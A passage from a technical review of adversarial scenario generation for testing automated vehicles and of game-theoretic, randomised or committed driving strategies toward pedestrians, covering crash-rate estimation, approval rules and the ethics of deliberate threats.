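The filters for physical limits worked less well. They reduced violations of the acceleration limit from 58.8% to 13.0%, but violations of the sideways acceleration limit only from 25.4% to 19.4%. Some paths that broke the limits evidently got through, although Wang and colleagues describe the filters as hard constraints.

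Knowing which vehicle collided with the ego vehicle is not enough to determine who was at fault. If the car in front brakes lawfully and the ego vehicle runs into it, the ego policy probably kept too small a gap. If a car cuts in two metres ahead and brakes, the other driver is at fault, even if that driver stayed on the road and obeyed every signal.

*Optimization-Guided Diffusion for Interactive Scene Generation* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2025) builds responsibility into the search itself. Its generator, Nexus-Omega, uses a diffusion model trained on recorded traffic and treats the encounter as a game. The ego vehicle tries to drive naturally and avoid a crash, while the attacker tries to disrupt it and stay close to the recorded patterns. The generator revises the two paths in turn, making each an approximate best response to the other. Each vehicle has to avoid collisions only within its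 own area of responsibility, so the attacker gains little by driving into the back of the ego vehicle and has to create situations that require the ego vehicle to act.

Li and colleagues report at-fault and not-at-fault collisions separately. For an IDM car, the rates were as follows.

| Collisions of the IDM car | Recorded scenes | Adversarial scenes |
|---|---|---|
| **At fault** | 1.34% | 15.62% |
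| **Not at fault** | 8.98% | 5.37% |

The at-fault rate was almost twelve times as high in the adversarial scenes, while the not-at-fault rate fell. The total of the two doubled, from 10.3% to 21.0%, so a tester who looked only at the total would greatly underestimate how much harder the adversarial scenes were for the IDM.

### Would a person drive like that?

Nie, Mei and colleagues (2025) point out in *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation Through Test-Time Preference Alignment* that a search rewarding only collisions can produce vehicles that spin on the spot or make impossible turns to reach the ego vehicle. They also warn against behaviour that is physically possible but extremely unlikely, because training on it could make a driving policy too cautious.

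Their generator, SAGE, treats staying within the road map's limits as a precondition and lets the tester choose how far to trade realism for aggression. Nie and colleagues trained one network that favours realistic paths, with parameters $\theta_{\text{real}}$, and another that favours aggressive ones, with parameters $\theta_{\text{adv}}$. A tester blends them by choosing a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1:

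$$\theta(\lambda) = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{real}} + \lambda\,\theta_{\text{adv}}.$$

A crash at a low $\lambda$ deserves more attention than one that occurs only near $\lambda = 1$. But $\lambda$ is a setting of the generator, not a probability, so a scene generated at $\lambda = 0.2$ could still occur only once in a million journeys.

Automatic checks of realism are also sometimes wrong. Li and colleagues counted a scene as valid if nobody collided, left the road or moved in a physically impossible way. Only 71.67% of the original recordings in nuPlan, a large collection of real driving, passed this check, and 13.62% of all the recordings apparently contained a collision. Real drivers do not crash that often, so the likely cause is errors in the recorded positions and sizes of the vehicles. In non-adversarial generation, 72.27% of Nexus-Omega's scenes passed, slightly more than the real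 ones. The check can catch gross errors, but passing it is weak evidence of how often people drive that way.

### Replayed and reactive traffic

In many tests, some vehicles follow a recorded path whatever happens around them. If the ego vehicle does this, the test does not examine a driving policy. KG-ASG's 92.6% success rate comes from such a test, in which the ego vehicle never braked or swerved to avoid a collision. Against a learned policy that could react, the rate was 39.0%.

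If the other vehicles follow recorded paths, they can run into an ego vehicle that drives differently from the person in the recording. For example, the IDM car may slow down to leave a larger gap where the recorded driver kept up with traffic, and the car behind hits it because it cannot react. This probably explains many of the IDM car's not-at-fault collisions in recorded scenes. In another of Li and colleagues' tests, where the ego vehicle followed the recorded human path, it had not-at-fault collisions in only 0.97% of scenes.

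If a controller avoids a crash, KG-ASG can plan a new attack against the path the controller drove and try again, up to five times. This raised its success rate by 8 percentage points against the IDM and by 14 against a controller called Expert. Like a recorded attack, this method is likely to work best against a deterministic controller.

Other generators let the adversary react during the run. *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles* (Pal, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) updates the adversary's plan at every step as the ego vehicle moves. Background vehicles follow the IDM, so they brake for the ego vehicle, but pedestrians and cyclists follow recordings. At first the adversary tended to aim at the ego vehicle's current position, which often caused sudden or unavoidable crashes, so the researchers made it aim at where the ego vehicle would be slightly later. This leaves the planner some time to respond.

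In these tests, planners often braked when it would have been better to steer around the danger. Pal and colleagues also found that their new planner did better in ordinary driving, but its performance dropped more in the adversarial scenes.

### From a worst case to a crash rate

A generator can crash a car in half of its runs without showing whether the car would crash once a week or once a century. Importance weighting can answer this if the tester knows how often each situation occurs in real traffic. Let $x$ be everything the other road users do in one run, $p(x)$ its probability in ordinary traffic and $q(x)$ its probability under the generator. Let $I(x)$ be 1 if the ego vehicle crashes and 0 otherwise. Then

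$$P(\text{crash}) = \sum_x p(x)\,I(x) = \sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,I(x) \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,I(x_i),$$

where $x_1,\dots,x_n$ are the generator's runs. Each crash counts less the more the generator exaggerated the behaviour that caused it.

Suppose another driver cuts in dangerously in 1 of every 10,000 encounters. The ego vehicle crashes in 20% of these cases and never otherwise, so its true crash rate is 2 in 100,000. If a generator makes half of all encounters dangerous cut-ins, 1,000 runs would produce about 500 cut-ins and 100 crashes, a raw crash rate of 10%. Each crash is weighted by the real cut-in frequency divided by the generated one, 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. The estimate is then 100 × 0.0002/1,000 = 0.00002, which matches the true rate. Its standard error is about 9.5% of the estimate. Reaching the same precision in ordinary simulated traffic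 would take about 5.6 million encounters.

The formula works only if the generator can produce every behavior that could cause a crash in real traffic. A deterministic adversary that always makes the same attack does not meet this condition. If the ego vehicle in the example also hits pedestrians who step out from behind vans, at a rate of 1 in 100,000 encounters, and the generator never simulates this, the estimate will miss a third of the crashes. A simple safeguard is to use ordinary traffic in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of runs. No weight can then exceed $1/\varepsilon$, so with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ no crash has a weight above 10.

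Long runs cause another difficulty, because the weight of a run is the product of the ratios for all its steps. If each ratio is either 0.5 or 1.5, the weight after 20 steps can be anything from about one in a million to more than 3,000, and a few runs may dominate the estimate. *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (Feng, Yan and colleagues, 2021) reduced this problem by changing the traffic only at a few critical moments. At all other steps, the vehicles behave as in ordinary traffic, so the ratio is 1. In a highway simulation, this method cut the required test distance by several orders of magnitude without biasing the estimate.

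The generator still has to learn when to act, and nearly all of its training data is uneventful driving. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) removed the uneventful moments from the training data and joined the critical ones together. They tested a real automated car on test tracks while software simulated the traffic around it, and reported that the evaluation was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than testing in ordinary traffic.

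The estimate depends on an accurate $p$. If dangerous cut-ins occur in 3 of every 10,000 encounters, the crash rate in the example is three times the estimate, and more simulation will not reveal the error. Traffic recordings mostly show how people behave around human drivers. If people learn that an automated car always brakes and start cutting in more often, the policy under test has changed $p$. A crash rate estimated from older recordings then omits the response that makes a fixed rule exploitable.

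### Reproducing a failure and checking a repair

If the policy and the simulator are deterministic, a single replay of a recorded crash shows whether a repair prevents it. The repaired policy may still crash if the other car arrives a tenth of a second later, so testers should also vary the scene and run a new search for crashes against the repaired policy. In practice, a nominally deterministic policy may not replay exactly, because parallel processors can add numbers in a different order each time and small rounding differences can grow.

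For a stochastic policy, one scene has a failure rate that testers must estimate. To know a rate $r$ to within a margin $e$ with 95% confidence, they need roughly

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,r(1-r)}{e^2}$$

runs. The recorded attack that caused a crash in about 22% of runs, described in the previous section, would need about 260 runs for a margin of 5 percentage points.

Checking a repair can take more runs. If the repaired policy still crashes in 1% of runs, it has a 37% chance of completing 100 runs without a crash. To show with 95% confidence that the crash rate is below 1%, testers need 299 crash-free runs, because $0.99^{299}$ is just under 0.05. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000. Testers still need these runs if they reuse the old random seed, because the repaired policy may use the random numbers in a different order, and a safe run may only reflect luckier draws.

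These numbers are for a single scene. Across varied traffic, engineers need many runs to estimate the crash rate of a deterministic policy too.

### What approval rules require

UN Regulation No. 157, which came into force in January 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane automatically. It requires them not to cause collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable, and in its original version it defines which cut-ins a system must be able to handle. If the car cutting in is slower and keeps its speed, and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds, the system must avoid a collision when the time to collision at the moment of entry into the lane is more than

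$$\frac{\Delta v}{2 \times 6\ \text{m/s}^2} + 0.35\ \text{s},$$

where $\Delta v$ is the closing speed. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, this is 1.18 seconds, or a gap of 11.8 m. Unlike ScenePilot's calculation, the rule allows for a delay and for less than maximum braking, so it excuses some crashes that a perfect driver would have avoided.

The European Union's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 for fully automated vehicles combines an audit of the manufacturer's safety case with tests on tracks and public roads, using scenarios suited to where the vehicle will operate. Manufacturers may use simulation as evidence if they show that it is credible. The regulation gives an indicative target of at most one death per 10 million hours of operation. Demonstrating this with 95% confidence by driving alone would take about 30 million hours without a death, so manufacturers need other kinds of evidence.

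Neither UN Regulation No. 157 nor the EU regulation requires a search for the best response to the vehicle's own policy, so a car can be approved without anyone measuring how exploitable it is. The UN forum responsible for Regulation No. 157 had scheduled a wider regulation on automated driving systems for adoption in June 2026. The United States has no type approval for cars, and manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

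## Randomised driving strategies

A car could occasionally go first, at random, instead of always yielding, so that pedestrians cannot be certain it will stop. Game theory gives the minimum frequency needed to deter them. Researchers have tried the idea in simulation and, in 2026, with a real vehicle.

### The mixed equilibrium of Chicken

Besides the two equilibria in which one side always goes, the Chicken table has a third in which both sides choose at random. Suppose the pedestrian goes with probability $q$. The car then gets $-100q$ on average by going and $-2q-(1-q) = -1-q$ by yielding. Mixing makes sense for the car only if these are equal, so

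$$-100q = -1-q, \qquad q = \frac{1}{99}.$$

The table is symmetric, so the car also goes with probability 1/99. Both go, and crash, in 1 of every 9,801 (99 × 99) encounters. Each side loses about 1.01 seconds on average, compared with 2 seconds for a car that pedestrians always exploit.

If a crash costs $L$ seconds instead of 100, each side goes with probability $1/(L-1)$ and loses $L/(L-1)$ seconds on average.

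| Cost of a crash | Each side goes | Both go |
|---|---|---|
| **100 seconds** | 1 time in 99 | 1 time in 9,801 |
| **10,000 seconds (2.8 hours)** | 1 time in 9,999 | 1 time in 100 million |
| **1,000,000 seconds (12 days)** | 1 time in 999,999 | 1 time in a trillion |

As the time lost per crash increases, the chance of a crash falls so fast that the average time lost to crashes per encounter also falls. For each side, this average is about 0.01 seconds when a crash loses them 100 seconds, and about a millionth of a second when it loses them a million seconds.

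The probability $1/(L-1)$ is also the amount of doubt that keeps pedestrians at the kerb in Millard-Ball's argument. Human drivers create this doubt because they are fallible, whereas a randomising car would create it by design.

The saving has two weaknesses. First, both sides yield in 98% of encounters, and the table assigns each a loss of only one second, which assumes they quickly sort out who goes first. Second, the mix doesn't protect the car against whatever the pedestrian does. The minimax theorem guarantees that the right mix does this in a zero-sum game, but Chicken is not zero-sum. If a pedestrian steps out every time, a car that goes with probability 1/99 loses 2.99 seconds on average and hits the pedestrian once in 99 encounters, whereas a car that always yields loses 2 seconds and hits nobody. Always yielding is the car's maximin strategy in this table, so randomising helps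 only if pedestrians respond to it.

### Sequential Chicken

Real pedestrians and cars repeatedly adjust their speed in response to each other as they approach. Fox, Camara and Markkula (2018), in *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?*, represent this by turning Chicken into a series of small games. The car is $y$ squares from the point where the paths cross, and the pedestrian is $x$ squares from it. On every turn, both simultaneously choose either SLOW, which moves them one square, or FAST, which moves them two. They cannot steer around each other, stop completely or communicate except through their speed.

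The value of a position is the pair of payoffs that the two sides can expect from it, and it depends on the four positions that can follow:

$$V_t(y,x) = \operatorname{Eq}_{m,n\in\{1,2\}}\; V_{t+1}(y-m,\,x-n).$$

Here $t$ is the number of turns played so far, $m$ and $n$ are the numbers of squares that the car and the pedestrian move, and $\operatorname{Eq}$ is the expected payoffs at the equilibrium of the resulting two-by-two game. Both players always move forward, so the game must end, and a computer can solve it backwards from the last squares.

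In a small version of the game, suppose a turn lasts one second, so each SLOW move loses half a second compared with a FAST one. The two sides crash if both are on square 0 or 1 at the same time, and each then loses 3 seconds. If both are two squares away, every combination of moves ends in a crash. If both are three squares away, the payoffs to each side are as follows.

| | Other side SLOW | Other side FAST |
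|---|---|---|
| **SLOW** | −3.5 | −0.5 |
| **FAST** | 0 | −3 |

Two SLOW moves lead to the position two squares away, where a crash is certain. If only one side slows, the other gets through ahead of it. Let $r$ be the probability that the other side slows. The two choices are equally good when

$$-3.5r - 0.5(1-r) = -3(1-r),$$

which gives $r \approx 0.42$ and an expected loss of 1.75 seconds for each side. This figure then enters the calculation for four squares away, and so on outwards. At even distances, the probability of slowing is 3% at ten squares, 11% at eight, 27% at six and 47% at four. At odd distances it rises from 17% at nine squares to 42% at three. Yielding becomes likelier because the players have fewer turns left in which to break the tie. Once one side slows and the other doesn't, the tie is over and the leader passes first without any more random choices.

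A higher crash penalty makes people yield earlier. If the penalty is 100 seconds, the same calculation gives a 52% chance of slowing at ten squares, instead of 3%. Researchers can therefore observe where people slow down and infer the crash penalty that best explains it.

This version of the game also shows that randomising may save the car no time. At the equilibrium, slowing now is as good as going now, but it is never better than letting the other side pass, because the other side may slow too, leaving both delayed and still in conflict. Each side therefore expects to lose at least as much as if it had given way at once. From seven squares away in the small version, each loses 0.81 seconds on average, compared with 0.5 for giving way, and 15% of encounters end in a "crash". The saving in the one-shot table came from the small loss it assigned when both sides yield. A case for randomising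 has to rest on something outside the two-player model, such as a busy street where each pedestrian who goes first is followed by another.

The effect of unequal crash costs is also unclear. In the one-shot table, each side's probability of going has to make the other side indifferent between going and yielding. If a crash costs the pedestrian a million seconds and the car 100, the pedestrian goes once in 99 encounters and the car once in 999,999, so the mixed equilibrium favours the side with more to lose. In *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust*, Camara and Fox (2022) report the opposite for Sequential Chicken, where the weaker side yields more often, and suggest that this could make it rational to buy a heavy car. The difference presumably comes from how the model selects one of several equilibria. Fox and colleagues proposed a method for this because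 a car has to choose one in real time, without any history with the pedestrian.

### Pedestrians against a real vehicle

Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, implemented Sequential Chicken in a small one-person automated vehicle. Its software estimated when the vehicle and an approaching pedestrian would reach the point where their paths crossed. If the times were close enough for a collision, it chose FAST or SLOW (half speed) at random, using the equilibrium probabilities, and it repeated this every half second. The crash penalty was set at 100 seconds.

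Twenty-seven people made 20 crossings each in front of the vehicle. The recordings contained 572 conflicts, in which the pedestrian and the vehicle were on course to collide. Pedestrians eventually won 57% of these and the vehicle 43%. In 26% of the conflicts, the pedestrian slowed at once.

The chance that a pedestrian had already yielded rose from almost nothing at 4 m from the crossing point to nearly 100% close to it, and the model reproduced this curve well. It did worse within the last metre, where it predicts that about half of those still in conflict will slow, but almost all of them did. The model fit best when it counted a crash as a loss of 3 seconds. People would presumably give up far more time than that to avoid being hit by a car, and Soni and Fox suggest millions of seconds.

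The conditions of the experiment explain much of the gap. Soni and Fox limited the vehicle to 0.2 m/s, at which a collision would be unlikely to hurt anyone. To match this, they told participants to put one foot on every floor tile, which slowed them to less than a third of normal walking speed. The motor ran only while a passenger held down a switch. This was the only protection against a collision, because the researchers had set the route planner to ignore pedestrians so that the vehicle would not steer around them. The passenger made three emergency stops. The participants involved said they had been testing the passenger and would not have been so aggressive otherwise.

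Soni and Fox also suggest an explanation based on personal space. The model counts a crash whenever both sides occupy the same small area, even if they don't touch. The 3 seconds may therefore measure how much people dislike a vehicle coming very close. The data can't separate this dislike from people's confidence that the vehicle was harmless or that the passenger would stop it.

The figure may also be low because the fit assumes that both sides play the same equilibrium. However, the vehicle acted as if a crash were as bad as losing 100 seconds, so it tended to slow early. A participant who noticed this over 20 crossings had good reason to keep walking, even if they strongly wanted to avoid a collision.

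The 57% figure is weak evidence of whether randomising gave the vehicle an advantage. The experimenter started the vehicle closer to the crossing point after each crossing the pedestrian won, and further away after each one the pedestrian lost. This produced plenty of conflicts but pushed the results towards an even split. The experiment also didn't compare the vehicle with one that always yielded. It shows that a real vehicle can run the strategy and that people's yielding roughly follows the predicted curve, although people might produce a similar curve simply by slowing down near a moving machine.

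Earlier experiments gave very different estimates of how much time people would give up to avoid a crash. When pairs of people walked towards each other in a laboratory, the best fit was also about 3 seconds, as Camara and Fox recount. They suggest that people treated the task as a competition. Camara, Dickinson and Fox (2021), in *Evaluating pedestrian interaction preferences with a game theoretic autonomous vehicle*, used virtual reality so that a car could appear to hit people without hurting them. In the first of three experiments, eleven participants met a virtual car driving at 15 to 30 km/h and crossed ahead of it in only 6 of 55 encounters. The fitted value of saving time was zero, so the data put no upper limit on how much time people would give up.

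In the third virtual experiment, six people met a small vehicle in a park. They crossed first in 34% of encounters, compared with about 10% in the first two experiments. Camara and colleagues attribute this to the vehicle's slow speed being lower, at 4 km/h, and not to its appearance. To fit the second and third experiments, they had to treat 32% and 21% of people's actions, respectively, as mistakes. A car maker could not take a reliable crash cost from any of these studies, and the frequency of the threat depends directly on that cost.

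### Randomising an overtake

Overtaking is a better case for randomising than a pedestrian crossing, because a car can pick a side at random without having to threaten anybody. Sessa and colleagues simulated a car driving at 20 m/s as it approaches a human driver travelling at 10 m/s. The car chooses one of 121 combinations of steering and acceleration, and the human chooses one of 11 steering angles.

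Their algorithm finds a mixed strategy by playing a long practice game against an imaginary adversary. The adversary gives a weight to each of the other driver's steering angles, and the car picks the manoeuvre that scores best on average under these weights. The adversary then shifts weight towards the angles against which the car has done badly. In round $t$, the weight of angle $\theta_i$ is

$$w_t(\theta_i) \propto \exp\Big(-\eta \sum_{j<t} f(x_j,\theta_i)\Big),$$

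where $x_j$ is the car's choice in round $j$, $f$ is its score and $\eta$ sets how fast the weights change. At the end, the car's strategy is to draw one of its past choices, each with equal probability.

In the overtaking game with a blocked attempt worth 0, this quickly leads to the even mix. The weights start equal, so either side is worth 0.5 to the car and braking is worth 0.3. If the car goes left first, then with $\eta = 0.5$ the weight on a driver who drifts left rises to 62%, which makes right the best choice in the second round. After that round, the car has scored equally against both kinds of driver, so the weights return to 50% and the cycle repeats. The car goes left half the time and right half the time, which guarantees an average of 0.5.

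Sessa and colleagues made the problem harder by hiding the score function from the algorithm, which had to estimate it from samples. They intended the scores to come from people judging simulated drives, but the experiment used a formula instead. The algorithm needed only 136 scores to prepare strategies for about 8,000 combinations of positions and speeds.

They then ran 1,000 simulations of 10 seconds each from the same starting point. Every two seconds, the car drew a new manoeuvre from the strategy for its current situation. It overtook in 408 runs and braked behind the other driver in the rest, travelling 169 m on average. A car following a fixed maximin rule never overtook and averaged 123 m.

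The other driver in these runs chose each steering angle with a probability that rose with his own expected score, which rewarded progress and penalised leaving the road or getting too close. He was not trying to block the car, so the maximin rule guarded against an opponent that the simulation did not include. A fixed rule that predicted this driver's behaviour might also have overtaken often, but the runs did not include one. The driver also responded to the car's probabilities rather than to the manoeuvre it had drawn. This assumes that the draw stayed hidden until he had acted, which may not be true on a road.

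Peters and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Mixed Strategies in Trajectory Games*, extended mixing to whole planned paths. In a trajectory game, each player chooses a path through space and time, and each player's result depends on both paths. Their method computes several candidate paths for a player together with the probability of choosing each one. A neural network trained in advance saves much of the computing time during the game. They tested the method on a game of tag between a pursuer and an evader. Tag rewards players for hiding where they will go next, whereas most drivers benefit when others can predict their moves, so success at tag is weak evidence for using the method in traffic.

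### Mixing fixed rules across a fleet

An operator can also keep pedestrians uncertain without randomising any car's behaviour, by running some cars on a yielding rule and others on an assertive one. Engineers can then test each car as a deterministic system, but a pedestrian doesn't know which kind is coming. Yoo and Slavkovik (2026) analyse this in *Bayesian Game-Theoretic Modeling of Pedestrian-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction* as a Bayesian game, in which a player does not know what type of opponent they face.

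Let $a$ be the pedestrian's payoff from a collision, $e$ the payoff from waiting and $c$ the payoff from crossing in front of a car that yields. If yielding cars stop and assertive cars don't, crossing is worthwhile when the share of yielding cars is at least

$$\bar p = \frac{e-a}{c-a}.$$

If a collision scores −100, waiting −1 and crossing safely 0, the threshold is 99%. In the Chicken table, where waiting causes a delay of 2 seconds if the car goes and 1 second if it yields, the threshold is 98/99. A fleet with one assertive car in 99 therefore creates the same doubt as a fleet in which every car goes with probability 1/99.

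The number of collisions can be very different, though. If the share of yielding cars is below the threshold, the only equilibrium is that pedestrians wait and every car goes, including the yielding ones. At or above the threshold, there is a second equilibrium in which pedestrians always cross, yielding cars stop and assertive cars drive on. With 99.5% yielding cars, this second equilibrium has a potential collision in 1 in 200 crossings, compared with 1 in 9,801 encounters at the mixed equilibrium of Chicken, where the pedestrian, like the car, rarely goes.

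Yoo and Slavkovik suggest keeping the share of yielding cars close to 1 but below it. In their own model, a share just under the threshold deters pedestrians from crossing at all, and a share above it allows an equilibrium with collisions. Their assertive car drives on because they give it a payoff of −0.1 for a collision and −0.2 for yielding. They limit this behaviour to dilemmas in which a collision is unavoidable, and expect the same car to yield at marked crossings and traffic lights, where pedestrians would have no reason to fear it.

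The two kinds of car also have to look the same. Yoo and Slavkovik hope that manufacturers will advertise the ethical principles their cars follow. If people can recognise an assertive car by its make, they will let that make pass and step out in front of the others.

### Injury, law and belief

If the random draw is "go" when a pedestrian is already in the way, the car has to drive at someone it could have avoided. The small probability makes this rare, but the designers have still programmed the car to do it. Camara and Fox, who support the game-theoretic approach, regard deliberate collisions as unethical. They add that a court might treat a death caused by such a program as premeditated, which would make it murder rather than manslaughter.

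The car could make the same random draw but still brake at the last moment if the pedestrian did not stop. This would remove most of the danger, but also most of the deterrent once people learned that the car always brakes in the end. Fox and colleagues found that some chance of collision is unavoidable in their model when the car's position is the only sign of its intentions. They suggest that other signals could reduce this chance.

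The law limits where a car could use such a strategy. At a marked crossing where pedestrians have priority, the car cannot legally go first, so it has nothing to randomise between. The best candidates are places without a clear legal priority, such as unmarked junctions and the pavements and pedestrian areas used by delivery robots. Even there, a collision that the manufacturer programmed is by definition foreseeable and preventable, and safety rules such as UN Regulation No. 157 prohibit such collisions for the systems they cover. Choosing at random which side to overtake on does not raise this problem when both sides are legal and clear.

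Pedestrians would also have to believe in the threat, and they have no practical way to check it. To be 95% sure that a car drives on less often than once in 99 encounters, somebody would have to see it yield about 295 times in a row. For a threat of one in a million, the number is about 3 million. An operator could therefore announce a threat and never carry it out without the public knowing. An auditor could find out by inspecting the software, but would then have to certify that the car sometimes doesn't stop for people.

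People do not need a precise figure to be cautious. Most pedestrians wait for human drivers, although nobody knows how often those drivers fail to stop. But in the Norwegian surveys, between 15% and 25% of respondents were unsure whether a shuttle would stop for them, although its makers had not designed it to create doubt. When people are already that uncertain, a programmed one-in-a-million chance of not stopping would not change anyone's decision. It would matter only once people were almost certain that automated cars always stop.

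### Small penalties in place of a crash

A car might discourage pedestrians with something much milder than a collision. Camara and Fox mention sounding the horn and spraying water, and report that two places in China have used water spray or public display screens against jaywalkers. They themselves propose that the car come uncomfortably close to the pedestrian. They draw on the anthropologist Edward Hall, who put the edge of intimate space at about 0.45 m from a person and the edge of personal space at about 1.2 m.

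A car can make a pedestrian uneasy while it is still some distance away. Camara and Fox define a trust zone, in which the pedestrian can no longer get out of the way in time but the car can still brake. For example, a pedestrian walking at 1.4 m/s needs 1.3 seconds to cross the path of a car 1.8 m wide. At 30 km/h, the car covers 10.7 m in that time. If it reacts in half a second and brakes at about 7 m/s², it needs a little over 9 m to stop. When the car is roughly 9 to 11 m away, the pedestrian's safety therefore depends on the car braking. A driver who brakes late uses this zone to put pressure on pedestrians.

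Milder penalties have to be much more frequent. If the crash in the Chicken table is replaced by a close pass that each side finds as bad as a 3-second delay, each side goes half the time at the mixed equilibrium, and a quarter of encounters end in a close pass. These passes injure nobody, but on average they are as bad for each side as a 0.75-second delay per encounter, compared with 0.01 seconds for the crashes in the original table. A penalty equivalent to less than 2 seconds would not deter anyone, because waiting would be worse.

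The table also gives the car the same loss as the pedestrian, which is right for a crash but not for embarrassment or fear. If the pedestrian loses 3 seconds from a close pass and the car loses nothing, the car does best by going every time, and the pedestrian's best response is to wait. The car then has no need to randomise and can follow a fixed rule of pushing through, as some human drivers do.

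Camara and colleagues argue that small penalties would let automated cars make progress within existing regulations. A year later, Camara and Fox are less sure and call the legal status of even small deliberate harms unclear. The closest precedent they know of is Facebook's experiment of showing some users sadder news without their consent, which drew wide criticism. A car that comes close to pedestrians on purpose leaves less room for errors in its sensors or brakes, and it frightens people who have done nothing wrong, such as someone who is slow to cross or hasn't seen it.

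Whether a city should accept randomised driving that frightens pedestrians, and how much of it, depends on how often people exploit automated vehicles. Camara and colleagues describe trials of automated minibuses in which some pedestrians learned within days that the buses always stopped, and began stepping out in front of them on purpose. This happened about once every three hours. Even if each incident delayed a bus by a full minute, the bus would lose only about 0.6% of its operating time. It is hard to justify frightening pedestrians to prevent such a small loss.

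## Commitment, punishment and the choice of equilibrium

In some games, a car does better when other people know what it will do, which randomising prevents. In the Chicken table, a pedestrian who knows that the car will go does best to wait, and the car loses nothing. A car that always yields is just as predictable, but people respond to it by going first.

A player commits by fixing a strategy and telling the other side what it is. The player who commits is the leader, the one who best-responds is the follower, and the outcome is a Stackelberg equilibrium. If the car commits to going with probability $p$ above 1/99, the pedestrian does better by waiting, and the car loses $1-p$ seconds on average.

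| How often the car goes | Pedestrian's best response | Car's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| **Never** | Go | 2 seconds |
| **Just under 1 time in 99** | Go | 2.99 seconds |
| **Just over 1 time in 99** | Yield | 0.99 seconds |
| **Half the time** | Yield | 0.5 seconds |
| **Always** | Yield | 0 seconds |

The car loses 1.01 seconds in the unannounced mixed equilibrium, so it does better with any commitment above the threshold. The best of these commitments is a deterministic rule. In this game, the always-yielding car loses time because it always yields, and it would save no time by hiding that rule.

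The table assumes that nobody steps out by mistake, but some people will always fail to look. If a share $e$ of pedestrians step out by mistake, a car that always goes loses $100e$ seconds on average, which is worse than always yielding once $e$ is above 2%. If a crash is valued at a million seconds, that threshold falls to two pedestrians in a million.

### Why a car that brakes for people cannot threaten them

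A car's announcement that it will go changes nothing unless pedestrians believe it. Once somebody is in the road, a car that can stop will stop, and a pedestrian who works this out by backward induction steps out. This makes the pedestrian the leader, because stepping into the road is a commitment that the car can detect, and the car's best response is to brake.

To make a threat believable, a player has to give up the option of backing down. In the contest that gave Chicken its name, a driver could do this by throwing the steering wheel out of the window in full view of the other driver. A train needs so much distance to stop that people wait at level crossings whatever they believe about the driver's intentions. Software could also commit a car to a threat, since the car has to follow its program on the road, but a manufacturer would have to write a program that drives at people it could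 have avoided. As long as manufacturers rightly refuse to do that, a car cannot make the first threat against a pedestrian.

A car can commit more easily when it deals with other cars, because it can use its position. Once it has entered a gap, the driver behind must either brake or hit it. The car doesn't have to be willing to crash, but it must enter early enough for the other driver to brake.

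### Committing to probabilities

Committing to a single action is not always best, as matching pennies shows. In *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, von Stengel and Zamir (2010) showed that a leader who can commit to probabilities over actions gets payoffs at least as high as in the simultaneous game, whether the players in that game reach a Nash equilibrium or a correlated one, in which they follow a shared signal. They compare sets of payoffs because ties can leave several outcomes possible. The basic reason for the result is that the leader can always announce its part of a Nash equilibrium, to which the follower's part is already a best response, and may find a better commitment.

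Leonardos and Melolidakis (2016), in *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games*, prove that when the best commitment is a single action, that action and the follower's best response form a Nash equilibrium of the game without commitment, except in games with certain ties. In Chicken, "car goes, pedestrian yields" is already such an equilibrium, and commitment only ensures that the players reach it.

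In a different crossing game, the car does best by committing to a mixed strategy. Karabag, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *When Should a Leader Act Suboptimally?*, describe a car that has the right of way and a pedestrian who may be fined for jaywalking. If the pedestrian crosses in front of a car that is proceeding, the car makes an emergency stop, so the game does not include crashes. The car's payoff is listed first.

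| | Pedestrian waits | Pedestrian crosses |
|---|---|---|
| **Car stops** | 0, 2 | 0, 1 |
| **Car proceeds** | 2, 0 | −8, 1 |

If the car always proceeds, the pedestrian crosses and the car gets −8. If the car always stops, the pedestrian waits for it to stop and then crosses legally, and the car gets 0. The only Nash equilibrium is mixed and also gives the car 0. But if the car commits to stopping slightly more than half the time, the pedestrian does better by waiting, and the car gets nearly 1 on average.

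This works only if the pedestrian knows the probabilities. Karabag and colleagues instead assume that people estimate them from earlier encounters. In a single earlier encounter, the pedestrian will have seen the car either stop or proceed, with about equal chances. After seeing it proceed, the pedestrian expects it to do so again and crosses. The car's average payoff in the second encounter is therefore −1.5, although the same strategy would yield 1 against a pedestrian who knew the probabilities. A car that always stops gets 0 from the second encounter onwards, because one observation is enough to learn its rule.

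Stopping more often than the minimum makes the car's strategy easier to recognise, but pedestrians still need many encounters to do so. A car that stops 60% of the time would average 0.8 against a fully informed pedestrian. After nine observed encounters, a pedestrian still misjudges which action is more common 27% of the time, and the car averages −0.27. After 25 encounters, the error falls to 15% and the average rises to about 0.18. Karabag and colleagues prove that the loss from being misread shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{k}$ after $k$ encounters, and that it vanishes after one encounter if the strategy is deterministic. They also tested people in a simulated driving environment, where the car did better with less random strategies, even though these were worse against a fully informed opponent.

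The advantage of a deterministic rule depends on people being able to see what it responds to. A car that stops whenever a pedestrian is more than a fixed distance away follows a deterministic rule, but Karabag and colleagues note that a pedestrian who cannot judge the exact distance may think the car acts at random.

### Planning on the other driver's response

A planner can use the idea of leadership without announcing anything. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, observe that cars which only predict other drivers' paths and stay out of the way tend to drive defensively. In their method, the car predicts how the driver will respond to each of its possible plans and chooses the plan with the best result for itself. If $x$ is the current state, $u_R$ the car's plan and $u_H$ the human driver's, the car solves

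$$\max_{u_R} R_R\big(x,u_R,u_H^*(x,u_R)\big), \qquad u_H^*(x,u_R) = \arg\max_{u_H} R_H(x,u_R,u_H).$$

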